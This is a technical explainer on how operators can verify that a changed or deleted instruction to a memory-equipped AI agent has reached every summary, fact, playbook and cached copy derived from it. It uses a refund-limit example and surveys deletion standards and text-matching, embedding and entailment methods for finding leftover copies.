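# Verifying that a change to an AI agent's instructions reached every copy it can read

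## What an agent reads and how its instructions get copied

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads some text, chooses an action (such as querying a database or replying to a customer), reads the result and repeats. It keeps nothing between calls, so apart from what training left in its weights, its only information is the context, which is the text that the surrounding software passes in for each call. The operator (the company or person who deploys and instructs the agent) therefore steers it mainly by putting the right text in the context.

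If a chatbot keeps no memory between conversations, an operator can change an instruction by editing the prompt, and the next conversation will use the new wording. Agents with lasting memory are harder to correct. As they work, they rewrite what they have read into summaries, extracted facts, cached results and stored procedures, which they read again later. Editing the original instruction changes none of these. So an operator who says a new rule is in force everywhere is making a claim about a collection of texts, most of which no person wrote and some of which no person has read.

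### What enters the context

*Explore the context window*, by the AI company Anthropic, walks through a session of its programming agent, Claude Code, with representative sizes in tokens (words or pieces of words). The system prompt, the standing instructions that come with the product, loads first and takes 4,200 tokens. The session then loads notes that the agent wrote to itself in earlier sessions (680 tokens), a description of the machine, the names of the available tools, one-line descriptions of skills (stored procedures that the agent can call up when needed), and two instruction files that people wrote, one for this user and one for this project. The total is about 7,850 tokens before the user types a request, which in this example takes another 45.

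Once the work starts, most of what enters the context is tool results. In the example, the agent opens a file, which adds 2,400 tokens, and search results and test output follow. Opening a file also loads any rule the project has tied to that file's directory. The agent can hand a research task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. In the example, the subagent loads the project's instruction file for itself, reads 6,100 tokens of other files and returns a 420-token summary. The main agent sees little else of the subagent's work. Summaries of deeper research often run to 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*.

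An agent's instructions can come from several places at once. Claude Code looks for instruction files at the level of the organisation, the user, the project and the user's private copy of the project, and joins all the files it finds end to end. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that no file overrides another, and that if two rules conflict the model "may pick one arbitrarily". The model gets all of this as text to take into account, and the software doesn't enforce any of it.

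A long session eventually fills the context window, which limits how much text one call can hold. The software then performs compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and the summary replaces the original messages in a new window. The effect on an instruction depends on how it entered the context. According to Anthropic, the system prompt is unchanged because it was never part of the message history, and the software re-reads the project's main instruction file and the agent's own notes from disk. Rules tied to a directory are lost until the agent next opens a matching file. The software restores skills that the agent has used, cutting each to 5,000 tokens and dropping the oldest once the total passes 25,000. Anthropic says the software also re-reads up to five of the files that the agent had read or edited.

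An agent can't reload an instruction from a file if someone gave it only in conversation, so compaction preserves only what the summary keeps, in the summary's wording. Anthropic advises users to move such instructions into a file. When an operator edits the main file, the agent reads the new text from disk at the next compaction or the next session. But the summary may still contain a sentence that the model wrote while the old text was in force, in which case the context window holds both old and new instructions.

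### The memory loop

Compaction serves a single session. For memory that lasts across sessions, most software follows a loop that *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes using mem0, an open-source memory library. When new messages arrive, the library searches its store for related memories by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. It then gives a language model the new messages, the memories it found and a short window of recent conversation (in mem0, the last ten messages). From these the model writes new memories, such as extracted facts, updates to older facts and summaries of a session. The library computes an embedding for each new memory and adds it to the index. In the paper's words, "memories are written from memories": once a memory is in the index, a search can bring it into any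 prompt, including the one from which the model writes the next batch.

Ameur and colleagues ran a version of this loop over 2,795 turns of recorded two-person conversation, with the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B as the writer, and got 967 memories. If everything in the prompt when the model wrote a memory counts as a direct parent, each memory had about 25 on average. Some of those parents were older summaries, and tracing them back to their own origins links a single memory to about 167 turns of conversation. The researchers had also planted 35 invented secrets in the conversations, such as a door code, and the model copied the exact secret into a memory in 14 cases. A larger writer, Qwen2.5-7B, did so for 60 of 71. These rates can't be assumed to hold for an operator's directives, which are a different kind of text, but verbatim copying is clearly ordinary in such a system.

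Some systems explicitly require memories to be rewritten. *Use and Disuse* (2026) gives the prompt for one, under which memories from earlier rounds "consolidate again together with the rest". Each pass makes narrative less detailed, dropping individual steps first and then outcomes. The model keeps knowledge in full without reassessing its worth, though it may merge identical items or revise an item based on a later statement. Under such a prompt, an outdated spending limit would be among the longest-lasting items in the store, unless a newer statement appeared and the model matched the two.

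In other places, the text changes as a model rewrites it. The experiments in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) included 19 problems from ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles, all of which GPT-5.4 solves without any memory. After repeated rounds of consolidation, its accuracy fell sharply, even though the correct solutions were available at every round. The same material also produced different memories depending on how the updates were ordered and grouped. Someone searching for copies therefore cannot predict the wording of a derived memory from the original text, even if they know that text exactly.

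The rewriting can also happen before a conversation ends. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now adds to its memory during a chat instead of summarising conversations afterwards. An operator who misstates a limit and corrects it two minutes later may already have a copy of the mistake to find and correct.

### A refund limit and its copies

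An artifact is any stored item that an agent can read: a message, log, summary, fact, cached result, embedding, skill or instruction file. A source is an artifact that came from outside the agent, like an operator's directive or a customer's message. A derived artifact is one that the agent or its memory software wrote from other artifacts, called its parents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes how this usually happens. Raw records of events turn into facts and preferences, successful episodes turn into procedures, and any of these may lead to an action outside the system, such as a payment.

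Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent. On 2 March the operator writes a directive, s, and over the next weeks the agent and its software produce five more artifacts.

| Artifact | What it is | What it holds | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Operator's directive | "Refunds up to $500 may be issued without a supervisor" | none |
| f | Extracted fact | The $500 figure again | s |
| r | Weekly summary | "small refunds do not need sign-off" | s |
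| p | Playbook entry | The advice in r, as a step to follow | r |
| c | Cached result | Approval of a $320 refund | f |
| l | Log line | A copy of s | s |

As a graph, three arrows leave s, for f, r and l. One arrow runs on from r to p, and another from f to c. No arrow can run backwards, since the agent only writes from what already exists. A record of these arrows is a lineage graph, or provenance graph. (In a working system r would have the rest of that week's messages as parents too.)

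The closure of a source is the source together with everything that descends from it, directly or through other artifacts. Ameur and colleagues define it for a set of items Φ as

Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅},

where Anc(o) means all the ancestors of o. The ancestors of p are r and s, and those of c are f and s. Both sets contain s, so p and c belong to the closure although the agent wrote neither of them from s itself. The closure of s is {s, f, r, p, c, l}, all six.

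On 1 June the operator lowers the limit to $100. Editing s leaves five artifacts from before the change, and they are out of date in different ways. The fact f is now false. The summary r and the playbook entry p contain no figure, so the agent has to guess what counts as small, and $320 may well look small to an agent that has approved such a refund before. The approval c was correct when it was made and should stay in the shop's accounts. It does harm only if the agent treats it as a precedent in June, when $320 is more than three times the limit. Similarly, l is an accurate record of the past but would mislead an agent that used it as guidance.

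The closure of s leaves out independent repetitions of the same information. If a shift manager had repeated the $500 figure to the agent in her own message in April, that message would be a separate source, and neither it nor its descendants would appear in the closure of s. Ameur and colleagues make the same point about a user who mentions her door code twice.

### Revising a rule and deleting a habit

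The operator also wants to remove the agent's learned habit of offering a refund before asking any questions. The agent stored this habit as a routine, and no person ever wrote it as an instruction.

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes a memory system in which a routine like this could arise. Agents log each task as an episode, and after every N episodes the software condenses the log into reusable procedures. An agent with a new task searches the procedures first and searches the raw episodes only if no procedure is relevant enough. The retrieval score combines relevance with importance, which for a procedure is its success rate. If the shop counts a quickly closed ticket as a success, a procedure that offers refunds early would score fairly well.

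Deleting the routine leaves those episodes in place, and the agent may write it again in the next round of consolidation. For the refund limit, the operator has to check what the agent made from s, but for the habit the operator also has to check the conversations that taught it. Unlike a revision, a deletion also leaves the agent with no newer text to compare with any old copy it finds.

Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, distinguish revisions that replace an earlier state, revisions that correct an error, and statements that seem to conflict but hold in different circumstances. They warn against handling all of these by simply favoring the newest entry. The refund change is a replacement. The $500 limit was correct until the end of May, and anyone checking April's refunds needs to know that. The paper also separates forgetting, which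 makes a memory less likely to surface while some form of it stays in store, from deleting, which changes what remains stored, active or recoverable.

ChatGPT users meet the same distinctions. A remark in a chat can give rise to a separate saved memory, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* cautions that deleting the chat does not necessarily delete that memory. To remove the information altogether, a user has to go through the memory summary, the saved memories, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only reduces how often the information comes up, and the original stays where it was. (Databases and backups can hold further copies below the level that an agent reads.)

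Researchers have paid much more attention to building up memories than to changing them. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 touch on retrieving memories and 200 on writing them, compared with 127 on updating and 66 on forgetting. Systems that support updates tend to replace only the one record and seldom re-examine what the agent wrote from the old version, so a corrected fact can sit beside outdated text based on the original.

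### Memory and weights

All six refund artifacts are external memory, text in files and databases that software can list, edit and delete one item at a time. An engineer cannot delete a fact from the model's weights, the numbers set by training, the way one deletes a row from a table. Ding and colleagues write that "Parametric memory has no tombstone", where parametric memory is what the weights store and a tombstone is a lasting mark that records a deletion. A separate field, machine unlearning, studies how to remove the influence of training data from weights, and Ameur and colleagues regard it as complementary to work on external memory.

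An agent's weights and its stored text are sometimes connected. Some experimental agents write what they learn into small add-on sets of weights while in use, and Ding and colleagues note that these updates leave no audit trail. Providers may also train on conversations. OpenAI may do so for personal ChatGPT accounts when the user has the relevant setting on, but by default it does not for business accounts. The unwanted habit may also already be in the weights. A model that training has made too agreeable might offer refunds early even with an empty memory, and deleting stored text would not stop it.

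## What it means for a change to have reached everything

An operator who announces that the $500 refund limit is gone could mean any of five things: that the directive s now contains a new figure, that no copy of the old wording remains, that nothing the agent wrote from s is still in use, that the agent is now as it would have been if s had never existed, or that even someone who stole the disks could not find out the old limit. These standards run roughly from weak to strong, though a store can meet a stronger one and still fail a weaker one. None of them suits a rule that was correct at first and later became wrong, so revisions need a separate standard.

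### Standards for the stored text

The weakest standard, the source edit, holds once the original record is gone or has new text. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, use the term "exact source-record deletion" when the software removes one record and its text and leaves any earlier summary alone. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) puts the consequence in a line of algebra. Let D⁻ be the descendants of a record before a deletion, and R the set of items that the operation removes. What remains is

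D⁺ = D⁻ \ R,

so if R contains only the record itself, every descendant stays, as all five do in the shop.

Saleh and colleagues gave agents an invented secret, had the software summarise the memory, and then deleted the source. One direct question recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in about two thirds of cases, and never from a matched agent that had not seen it. The summary was just the records joined end to end, so the rate is weak evidence about memories that paraphrase. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found no statistical difference, on either of two models, between what the summaries still held after deleting only the raw record and after doing nothing.

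The next standard, text match, requires that no artifact the agent can read contain the old wording. Suppose the shift manager did repeat the $500 figure in a message in April. A search for "$500" then finds s, f, l and her message. Once the operator has corrected all four, the store passes, although the agent can still read in r and p that small refunds need no sign-off and can still see an approval for $320 in c. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading a clean search can be. In tests with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the researchers redacted a revoked user preference from its source, and the agent still acted on the preference in 80% of episodes without once printing it.

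The closure-repair standard drops the search for words and follows the lineage graph instead. Every item in the closure of s must either be out of the agent's reach or have a successor written from material that is still valid. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, defines the deletion half for conversations. Let H be the history, m the unwanted message, and Dep(m) the set of m and every message that the model wrote with m, or with something descended from m, in its context. A redacted history H′ counts as a deletion of m if

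H′ ∩ Dep(m) = ∅ and H′ ∪ Dep(m) = H.

The first condition removes everything m may have influenced, and the second keeps everything else. Ohrimenko adds that the messages don't have to be physically deleted, as long as the model can no longer read them.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also covers rebuilding, and treats deletions and corrections as different events. When an operator invalidates a set of roots F, the software withdraws F and all its descendants, a set written C(F). It may then write successors using only the retained support. For a deletion, that is V \ C(F), the rest of the store V. For a correction, it is (V \ C(F)) ∪ X, where X contains the replacements the operator has supplied. So after a correction, the software can write a new f from the June directive. If it deletes the routine of offering refunds early, it has no replacement to work from, and must either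 rebuild from unaffected records or leave a gap.

How much this guarantees depends on the graph. Ameur and colleagues prove that everything outside the closure of s is independent of the content of s if the sources are independent of one another and the graph records, as each artifact's parents, everything the model saw when it wrote that artifact (the sound lineage rule). The lemma doesn't cover information already in the model's weights, information that other sources repeat, or anything someone copied out of the system earlier. The shift manager's message is outside the closure and repeats the figure, so the shop can meet the closure-repair standard and still fail the text match.

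### As if the source had never existed

Cryptographers have worked out exact versions of the no-trace standard, with the aim of saying what a company owes to a person who asks it to erase personal data. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, compare two runs of the same system. In the real run, a data collector X receives data from a person Y, who later asks X to delete all of it. Meanwhile X deals with the rest of the world, Z. In the ideal run, Y stays silent throughout. X is "deletion-compliant" if no test D can tell the runs apart from X's memory and Z's view of events:

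|Pr[D(state_X, view_Z) = 1 in the real run] − Pr[D(state_X, view_Z) = 1 in the ideal run]| ≤ ε(λ).

Here λ is a security parameter and ε is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/λᵏ for every k. The bound must hold for every efficient Y and Z. The memory includes its layout, because a gap where a file used to be can reveal the file's size and perhaps its owner.

Because Z's view counts too, X may never reveal Y's data to anyone. If the operator is Y and the customers are in Z, the shop's agent fails as soon as it pays one customer $320 in reliance on s, whatever the operator cleans up afterwards. Garg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They assume an honest collector, because a dishonest one could keep a secret copy, so no collector can in general prove a deletion to outsiders. They also do not hold the collector responsible for dependencies it cannot see. For example, a site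 might give a user a pseudonym computed from her real name. If she opens a second account under that pseudonym and then deletes the first, the second still encodes her name, but the site has no way of knowing it.

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, point out that this definition rules out social networks and messaging apps. They propose a weaker requirement, that a simulator that knows only what Z has seen must be able to produce a memory state indistinguishable from X's. X may then keep whatever the outside world already knows. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, reply that this permits too much, since a public bulletin board might never have to delete a post that someone had read. By the same logic, the shop could keep the $500 rule once a customer had heard of it.

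Cohen and colleagues propose "deletion-as-control" instead. A controller C may use Y's data freely until the deletion request. Afterwards, there must be a plausible history of C's memory that leaves Y out. In the ideal run Y is absent, and a dummy replays word for word the messages that everyone else (E) sent in the real run. A simulator sees those messages, C's original random bits R and C's final state, and chooses new random bits R′ for the ideal run. C complies if some simulator achieves, for every E and Y,

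1. R′ ≈ R, up to (ε, δ), and
2. state′ = state, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Two distributions P and Q are (ε, δ)-close if P(A) ≤ e^ε·Q(A) + δ and Q(A) ≤ e^ε·P(A) + δ for every event A. The replay includes other people's messages, so if Bob copied Alice's posts onto a bulletin board, his copies may stay after she deletes hers.

Yao and colleagues apply the idea to a running agent. The agent's state after step t is R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t), where o_t is what it observes at that step and F is the model with its surrounding software. If the unwanted item z is removed from the observation in which it arrived and the other observations are unchanged, the same equation gives R_T^{−z}, the state of a twin agent that never received z. A forgetting operation U is exact if U(R_T, z) = R_T^{−z}. If the model samples its words at random, the two agents' future behaviour need only agree to within ε.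 Replaying the agent without z is exact if decoding is deterministic, the other observations match the twin's, and the agent has done nothing irreversible outside the system since z arrived.

The shop's agent has paid out a $320 refund, so that last condition fails. Comparing the agent with one that had never read s is also the wrong test for the refund limit, because that agent would have had no authority to approve the refund. Removing every trace of s would therefore delete a correct approval from the shop's accounts.

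### Out of a thief's reach

The unrecoverability standard requires that forgotten text stay hidden from someone who later takes the storage and the current keys. Ameur and colleagues define it as a game in which an attacker sees everything the store writes, including ciphertexts it later overwrites or deletes. The attacker submits two texts of equal length, and the store uses a secret coin flip b to choose which one to keep as an item in the closure of something it will later forget. After the deletion, the attacker receives the current keys and makes a guess b′ at the value of b. The store is secure if |2·Pr[b′ = b] − 1| is negligible for every efficient attacker.

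This is stricter about old backups than the no-trace definitions, but looser about traces. The item's tag and its place in the lineage graph remain visible, so an attacker can see that something is missing. The definition by Garg and colleagues does not allow the collector to keep even a record that there was something to delete. This kind of protection is valuable for a door code but hardly needed for an old refund limit, which customers already know.

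### A standard for revisions

In June, the operator wants the agent to apply the $100 limit to every refund from now on, and still to treat $500 as the limit that applied in April. A change meets the current-rule standard if, whenever the agent reads its memory for a decision that the directive covers, it receives the current version as the rule in force and older versions, or text derived from them, only as history. The old text may stay in the store.

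Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, call the underlying property retrieval-time validity, meaning that a record is still current when the agent reads it. A query to the agent's memory returns the k most similar records. For each record, the store may report that it is revoked, report that it is current, or show the caller no status. A store exposes the agent if any returned record carries the revoked policy. The standard therefore requires that no relevant query return such a record, and that the replacement turn up.

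Even a correct status flag helps only if the software filters on it, because the agent usually gets only the text of each record. The value ρ = 0 is also ambiguous, since it can mean either that the store has checked a record or that it has never checked it. If the operator marks s as revoked, the summary r and the playbook entry p keep their zeros and pass through the filter. Shen and colleagues found enforcement failing in three ways: the store never recorded the revocation, recorded it but did not expose it to the application, or exposed it and returned the record anyway. For derived items, *MemShift* (2026) measures enforcement by how often a read after a change in the inputs reflects that change.

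Some designs keep outdated information but limit its use. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* describes Kumiho, a memory system that never alters old revisions, marks the active one with a movable tag, and leaves deprecated ones out of normal retrieval unless someone asks for them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) states a similar aim for permissions. When one expires, its authority over the current action "drops to zero", and it should influence only audits and reasoning about the past.

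### Six premises

The claim that a change reached everything then breaks down into six premises:

1. The operator has a list of every artifact that the agent can read.
2. The lineage graph records every derivation.
3. The operator has withdrawn, rebuilt or overruled everything downstream of the old source.
4. Nothing that remains carries the old content in other words.
5. Nothing later restores it.
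6. The agent's behaviour agrees with the change.

The first three together amount to closure repair. For text that stays in the store, they instead amount to the part of the current-rule standard that concerns descendants of s. The second depends on the first and the third on the second, because a graph can't include an artifact that nobody knows about, and an operator can't withdraw a descendant that the graph doesn't show.

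Premise 4 covers what the graph misses, and it is the hardest to establish. Saleh and colleagues stored a secret as three labelled pieces in separate records, with a public rule for joining them. The full string appeared nowhere, yet Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3 models rebuilt it exactly in 62–99% of cases. Content can also survive in records that were never copies. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee table from which someone deletes one engineer's pay band. Two colleagues on the same team, with the same title and level, are both in band B4, so anyone can infer the deleted value. Someone could similarly infer the old limit from the shop's log if it shows a run of unsupervised approvals that stops just short of $500.

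Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that any guarantee is relative to the dependencies that somebody has written down. If Σ is that set and Σ* the true one, then

Leak(Σ*) ≤ Leak(Σ) + Slack(Σ* \ Σ),

and a deletion mechanism controls only the first term. An operator can honestly say which routes to the old content the check covered, but can't say that there are no others.

Premise 5 is that the change must last. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that erasure must be maintained, because new records or a new summary can open a new route to the deleted information. In an agent, the next round of memory consolidation may open one. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that compares each proposed memory with a fingerprint of the deleted string. The filter stopped the exact string from returning but did nothing about copies already in memory, so establishing premise 5 does not establish premises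 3 and 4.

Premise 6 is mainly evidence for the other five rather than a separate requirement. If the agent still approves $320 in June, then one of the others is false or the cause is in the weights. Good behaviour is weaker evidence that the other premises are true. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can succeed at a task while a deleted fact still influences its answer, and Saleh and colleagues found replies that contained the secret but were counted as failures to recover it because the scoring program checked the wrong field. Comparing the agent with a matched one that never saw the source makes the evidence stronger.

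### Hard cases

The standards differ when an independent source repeats the rule, as the shift manager's April message does. Closure repair ignores the message, and deletion-as-control lets it stand, just as it lets Bob's copies of Alice's posts stand. *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) would have it deleted. Under the paper's rule for databases, nobody may be able to infer more about a deleted value than they could before it entered the database. Suppose a record has the area code 949 and someone then adds the city, Irvine, which has only two area codes. Deleting the code now means deleting the city too, but the city could stay if it had been there first. Likewise, the manager's message would have to go because it came after s (given a rule that links the two), but the same message written in February could remain. Deletion-as-control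 and the database rule both make sense for a person withdrawing her own data, but neither helps the operator, who needs the $500 figure to lose its force no matter who wrote it or when. Only the current-rule standard requires that, and to meet it somebody has to find the manager's message and mark it as overruled.

Only one number changed, so most of what the agent wrote from s is still true in June, including the sentence "small refunds do not need sign-off". The software could withdraw r, rewrite it from the new directive and get the same sentence back. Closure repair would then hold, but r would be no clearer than before, and the agent would apply it correctly only if the $100 figure were in the same context. Behavioural tests can show which rule the agent is following only if they use requests above $100 and up to $500, because the old and new rules agree on other amounts, such as $60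 or $700.

The shop must keep an audit log with the old text. While that log exists, the shop fails the no-trace standard, and it also fails unrecoverability if the current keys open the log. It can still meet closure repair and the text match by moving the log to where the agent can't read it. If the agent has to answer questions about April's refunds, it must be able to read the log, which leaves only the current-rule standard. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes, however, that some systems cannot lawfully or safely keep complete traces, and lists redacting single fields and shortening retention among the alternatives.

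The agent learned the habit of early refunds from examples rather than an instruction, so a text search has no original wording to look for. Closure repair needs a source, and here the sources are dozens of ordinary tickets. Deletion-as-control doesn't help unless the operator names those tickets for deletion, because the replay otherwise includes the customers' messages and the habit returns. *MemCut* (2026) studied facts that an agent can recover only by combining scattered evidence. After a clean-up, facts that followed from a chain of relations were the easiest to recover in 12 of 16 configurations, since their evidence seldom shares the wording of the deletion request. Facts that came from aggregating records were the hardest to recover in all 16. A habit learned from many tickets looks more like an aggregate, which is mildly encouraging, though *MemCut* studied facts rather than behaviour.

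Even deleting an instruction without leaving a trace might not end the agent's habit, because the habit may also be in the model's weights. The operator may do better to replace the instruction with a new one, such as "ask what went wrong before offering a refund", so that the agent has a current rule to read.

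## Searching for the old wording, and why paraphrases survive

The simplest way to look for leftovers is to search the agent's memory for the old text. The operator needs access to the store and an idea of what to look for, but no lineage graph. Search methods range from matching a string to having a language model read every item. More elaborate methods catch more rewordings, but they take more compute and usually raise more false alarms. Revised rules are hard to handle with nearly all of these methods, because the new directive may look more like the old one than any paraphrase of the old one does.

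### Matching strings

In the shop, a search for "$500" finds the directive s, the fact f and the log line l. It misses the summary r and the playbook entry p, which contain no figure, and the approval c, whose figure is $320.

A hit is strong evidence, especially when the string is very unlikely to appear by chance. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* relied on this by planting unique strings called canaries, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, drawn from about 5.6 billion possibilities. If the agent later produced one, it had to have come from the planted message. The paper acknowledges that real deletion requests concern facts that a model can paraphrase, and string matching can't detect paraphrases. A canary is also a poor stand-in for a directive. When the software stored key facts in place of raw messages, the share of attempts in which attackers extracted canaries from Gemma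 3 12B fell from 73% to 29%, but the agent's score on questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%. A canary attached to a rule could therefore disappear from a summary that still contained the rule.

Ameur and colleagues also counted vaguer traces. Their 1.5-billion-parameter writer copied 14 of the 35 planted secrets exactly but carried over the topic of 22, so for at least eight secrets, a search for the exact string would have missed a memory on the same subject. A vague trace of a door code hardly matters, since knowing that Alice has a new code doesn't open her door, but it can matter a great deal for a directive, because an agent can act on a vague version such as "small refunds do not need sign-off".

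Normalised matching ignores differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. A regular expression can also match different forms of the same value, so one pattern can cover "$500", "USD 500.00" and "five hundred dollars". Neither would find r, p or c, and both are easy to get slightly wrong. The phrase matcher in *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) deleted punctuation without leaving a space, which joined a phrase to an adjacent word when a quotation mark or equals sign separated them. The matcher missed those leaks, so the paper reports all its leakage rates as lower bounds. A pattern that is too loose matches unrelated text. Without the dollar sign, "500" also matches order numbers and bottle sizes in millilitres.

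Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, tested thirteen memory configurations, some built on Yang's own product, on 385 difficult cases of updating and deletion. Systems that used no language model passed at most 5% of the cases in which one identifier appeared with different capitals, spacing or separators, and none of those in which a name appeared in two scripts. Systems that used a model when writing memories solved the spelling problem completely, but failed every case in which two identifiers began alike, such as alice@x and alice.smith@x, and the user wanted to delete only one. Calling a model during deletion helped with both problems.

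### Word overlap and embeddings

A program can also score how many words two texts share. One common score, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words in both texts by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The directive s ("Refunds up to $500 may be issued without a supervisor") has ten distinct words and r has six. They share only "refunds", so the score is 1/15, or about 0.07. Suppose the June directive is the same sentence as s with $100 in place of $500. The two then share nine of their eleven distinct words, so the score is about 0.82. Any threshold low enough to flag r also flags the rule the operator has just written.

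Embedding similarity is meant to get past the choice of words. It compares the directions of two embeddings, u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Plagiarism research gives a rough idea of how much embeddings improve on matching words. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, had three language models paraphrase paragraphs from scientific papers and placed the results in other papers. A 2012 detector that looks for shared runs of words found 8% of the paraphrased text. The best embedding method found 82%, but 42% of the text it flagged was a false alarm. The same method found only 45% on an older collection that was poorly suited to its paragraph-by-paragraph comparison. The method's threshold came from labelled training pairs, which a shop wouldn't have for its own memory, and a scientific paragraph offers far more to compare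 than a six-word summary.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested an automatic judge of whether two sentences are paraphrases, using a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The judge found 57% of the true paraphrases, 64% of the pairs it accepted were correct, and its overall accuracy was 82%. These figures imply that it accepted about one in ten of the pairs that were not paraphrases. In a store the size of the one Ameur and colleagues built, with 967 memories and only r and p to find, a detector with these error rates would raise about 100 false alarms and find one of the two. The same error rates would be tolerable if half the store were residue.

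### When the new rule differs by one number

A false alarm after a deletion wastes some reading time or leads to the loss of a harmless memory, but after a revision the text most likely to trigger one is the new rule itself. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compared stored facts with restatements and with contradictions, such as a changed port number. The contradictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.812 to the original and the restatements 0.800, since changing a value is a smaller edit than rewording a sentence. No similarity threshold for recognising restatements had a precision above 0.67. Yadav sells a memory product that avoids such thresholds. The difference between the averages also means little with only 22 contradictions and 32 restatements. The overlap is harder to dismiss, because both groups ranged from about 0.5 to 1.000, so at least one contradiction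 had practically the same embedding as the fact it contradicted.

Larger tests also find that embeddings are bad with numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a figure. If the question is who owns over 15% of a company, a good embedding should place it nearer to "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" than to the same sentence with 5%. Thirteen embedding models chose correctly 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. For three-digit whole numbers, such as the $500 and $100 refund limits, the average was 50.6%. According to *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), in 19 of 24 models, similarity between numbers follows how they are written more closely than how large they are, and the two refund limits differ by only one digit.

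The operator could instead search for stored text that contradicts the new directive. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) explain in *MOLDCAST* why cosine similarity is the wrong tool for this. If a statement and its paraphrase both contradict a third sentence, a cosine score that is high for contradictions must place both near the third sentence. That also places them near each other, so the score would wrongly mark them as contradictory. To test detectors, the two researchers used pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit, 61% of which changed a number. They searched for one sentence in each pair with a paraphrase of the other, and cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one in 1.2% of cases.

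Their own method describes each text by n learned slots. In slot c, a text has a commitment a_c between 0 and 1 (whether it says anything there) and a value v_c (what it says). The clash between a query q and a stored text d is

K(q, d) = (1/n) Σ_c a_c^q a_c^d ‖v_c^q − v_c^d‖²,

which is large only where both texts commit to a slot and their values differ. The retrieval score adds a multiple of K to the cosine similarity. This put the contradiction first in 39.9% of cases, against 12.1% for the best earlier method, so it still failed more often than not. The learned values mostly record which digits a sentence contains and carry no sense of size. To such a detector, an approval for $60 would clash with the new $100 limit about as badly as one for $320, though only the second breaks the rule.

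The 1.2% result also means that cosine similarity almost always scores the agreeing sentence above the contradicting one. An operator who has both directives could therefore score each artifact against the old and the new, and flag whatever is closer to the old. But the paraphrases in this test came from machine translation into German and back, and Banerjee and Usbeck kept only those that preserved every number. A search for "500" would find text like that anyway. The comparison is of little use for r and p, which contain no number to make them more similar to either directive.

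### Entailment models and judges

An entailment model reads two texts together and decides whether the second must be true if the first is. Reading them together makes the judgment more accurate, but the software can't do this work in advance, as it can with embeddings. Banerjee and Usbeck compared their method with an earlier one for finding contradictions, which was at least 200 times faster than an entailment model.

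*Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) gives a prompt that has a general language model do the same job. The model receives a numbered list of stored facts and a claim, picks the fact that best matches the claim, and answers YES, PARTIAL or NO. Suppose the stored fact is r and the claim is "a $320 refund needs no supervisor". PARTIAL seems right, since r is about small refunds and doesn't define small. The answer is also PARTIAL if the claim is about a $60 refund, which the June directive allows. Since r doesn't contradict the June directive either, even a perfect entailment model has no grounds for calling r out of date. The operator has to decide whether a sentence that fits both rules is safe to leave alone.

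The same paper's prompt for writing memories can leave outdated facts in memory when the model misses a conflict. The model is supposed to replace a fact only when a new observation contradicts it, and otherwise to merge the two and preserve every existing detail. Merging, which the prompt calls "update", is also the default for unclear cases: "If in doubt, use 'update'". A model that failed to notice that $100 replaces $500 would then store both figures in one sentence.

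To save money, systems often run cheap tests first. *MEMOIR* (2026) selects pairs of memories with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, keeps those in which a word-based check finds signs of conflict, and runs three differently worded judge prompts on each remaining pair. If at least two of the three verdicts are that the newer memory supersedes the older, the software retires the older one but keeps it for the record. Pairs dropped by the earlier checks are never judged. The fact f might well pass both checks, but r would pass only if it were close in wording to the June directive and also appeared to conflict with it.

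*HEAMS* (2026) looks for an exact match and calls a judge only if that fails. The judge is instructed to accept harmless paraphrases and to ignore which date the memory software substituted for a phrase like "last month". Those instructions make sense for testing whether a memory system kept a fact. An operator checking a revision would need different ones, because a date may be the only difference between a rule and a note about what the rule used to be.

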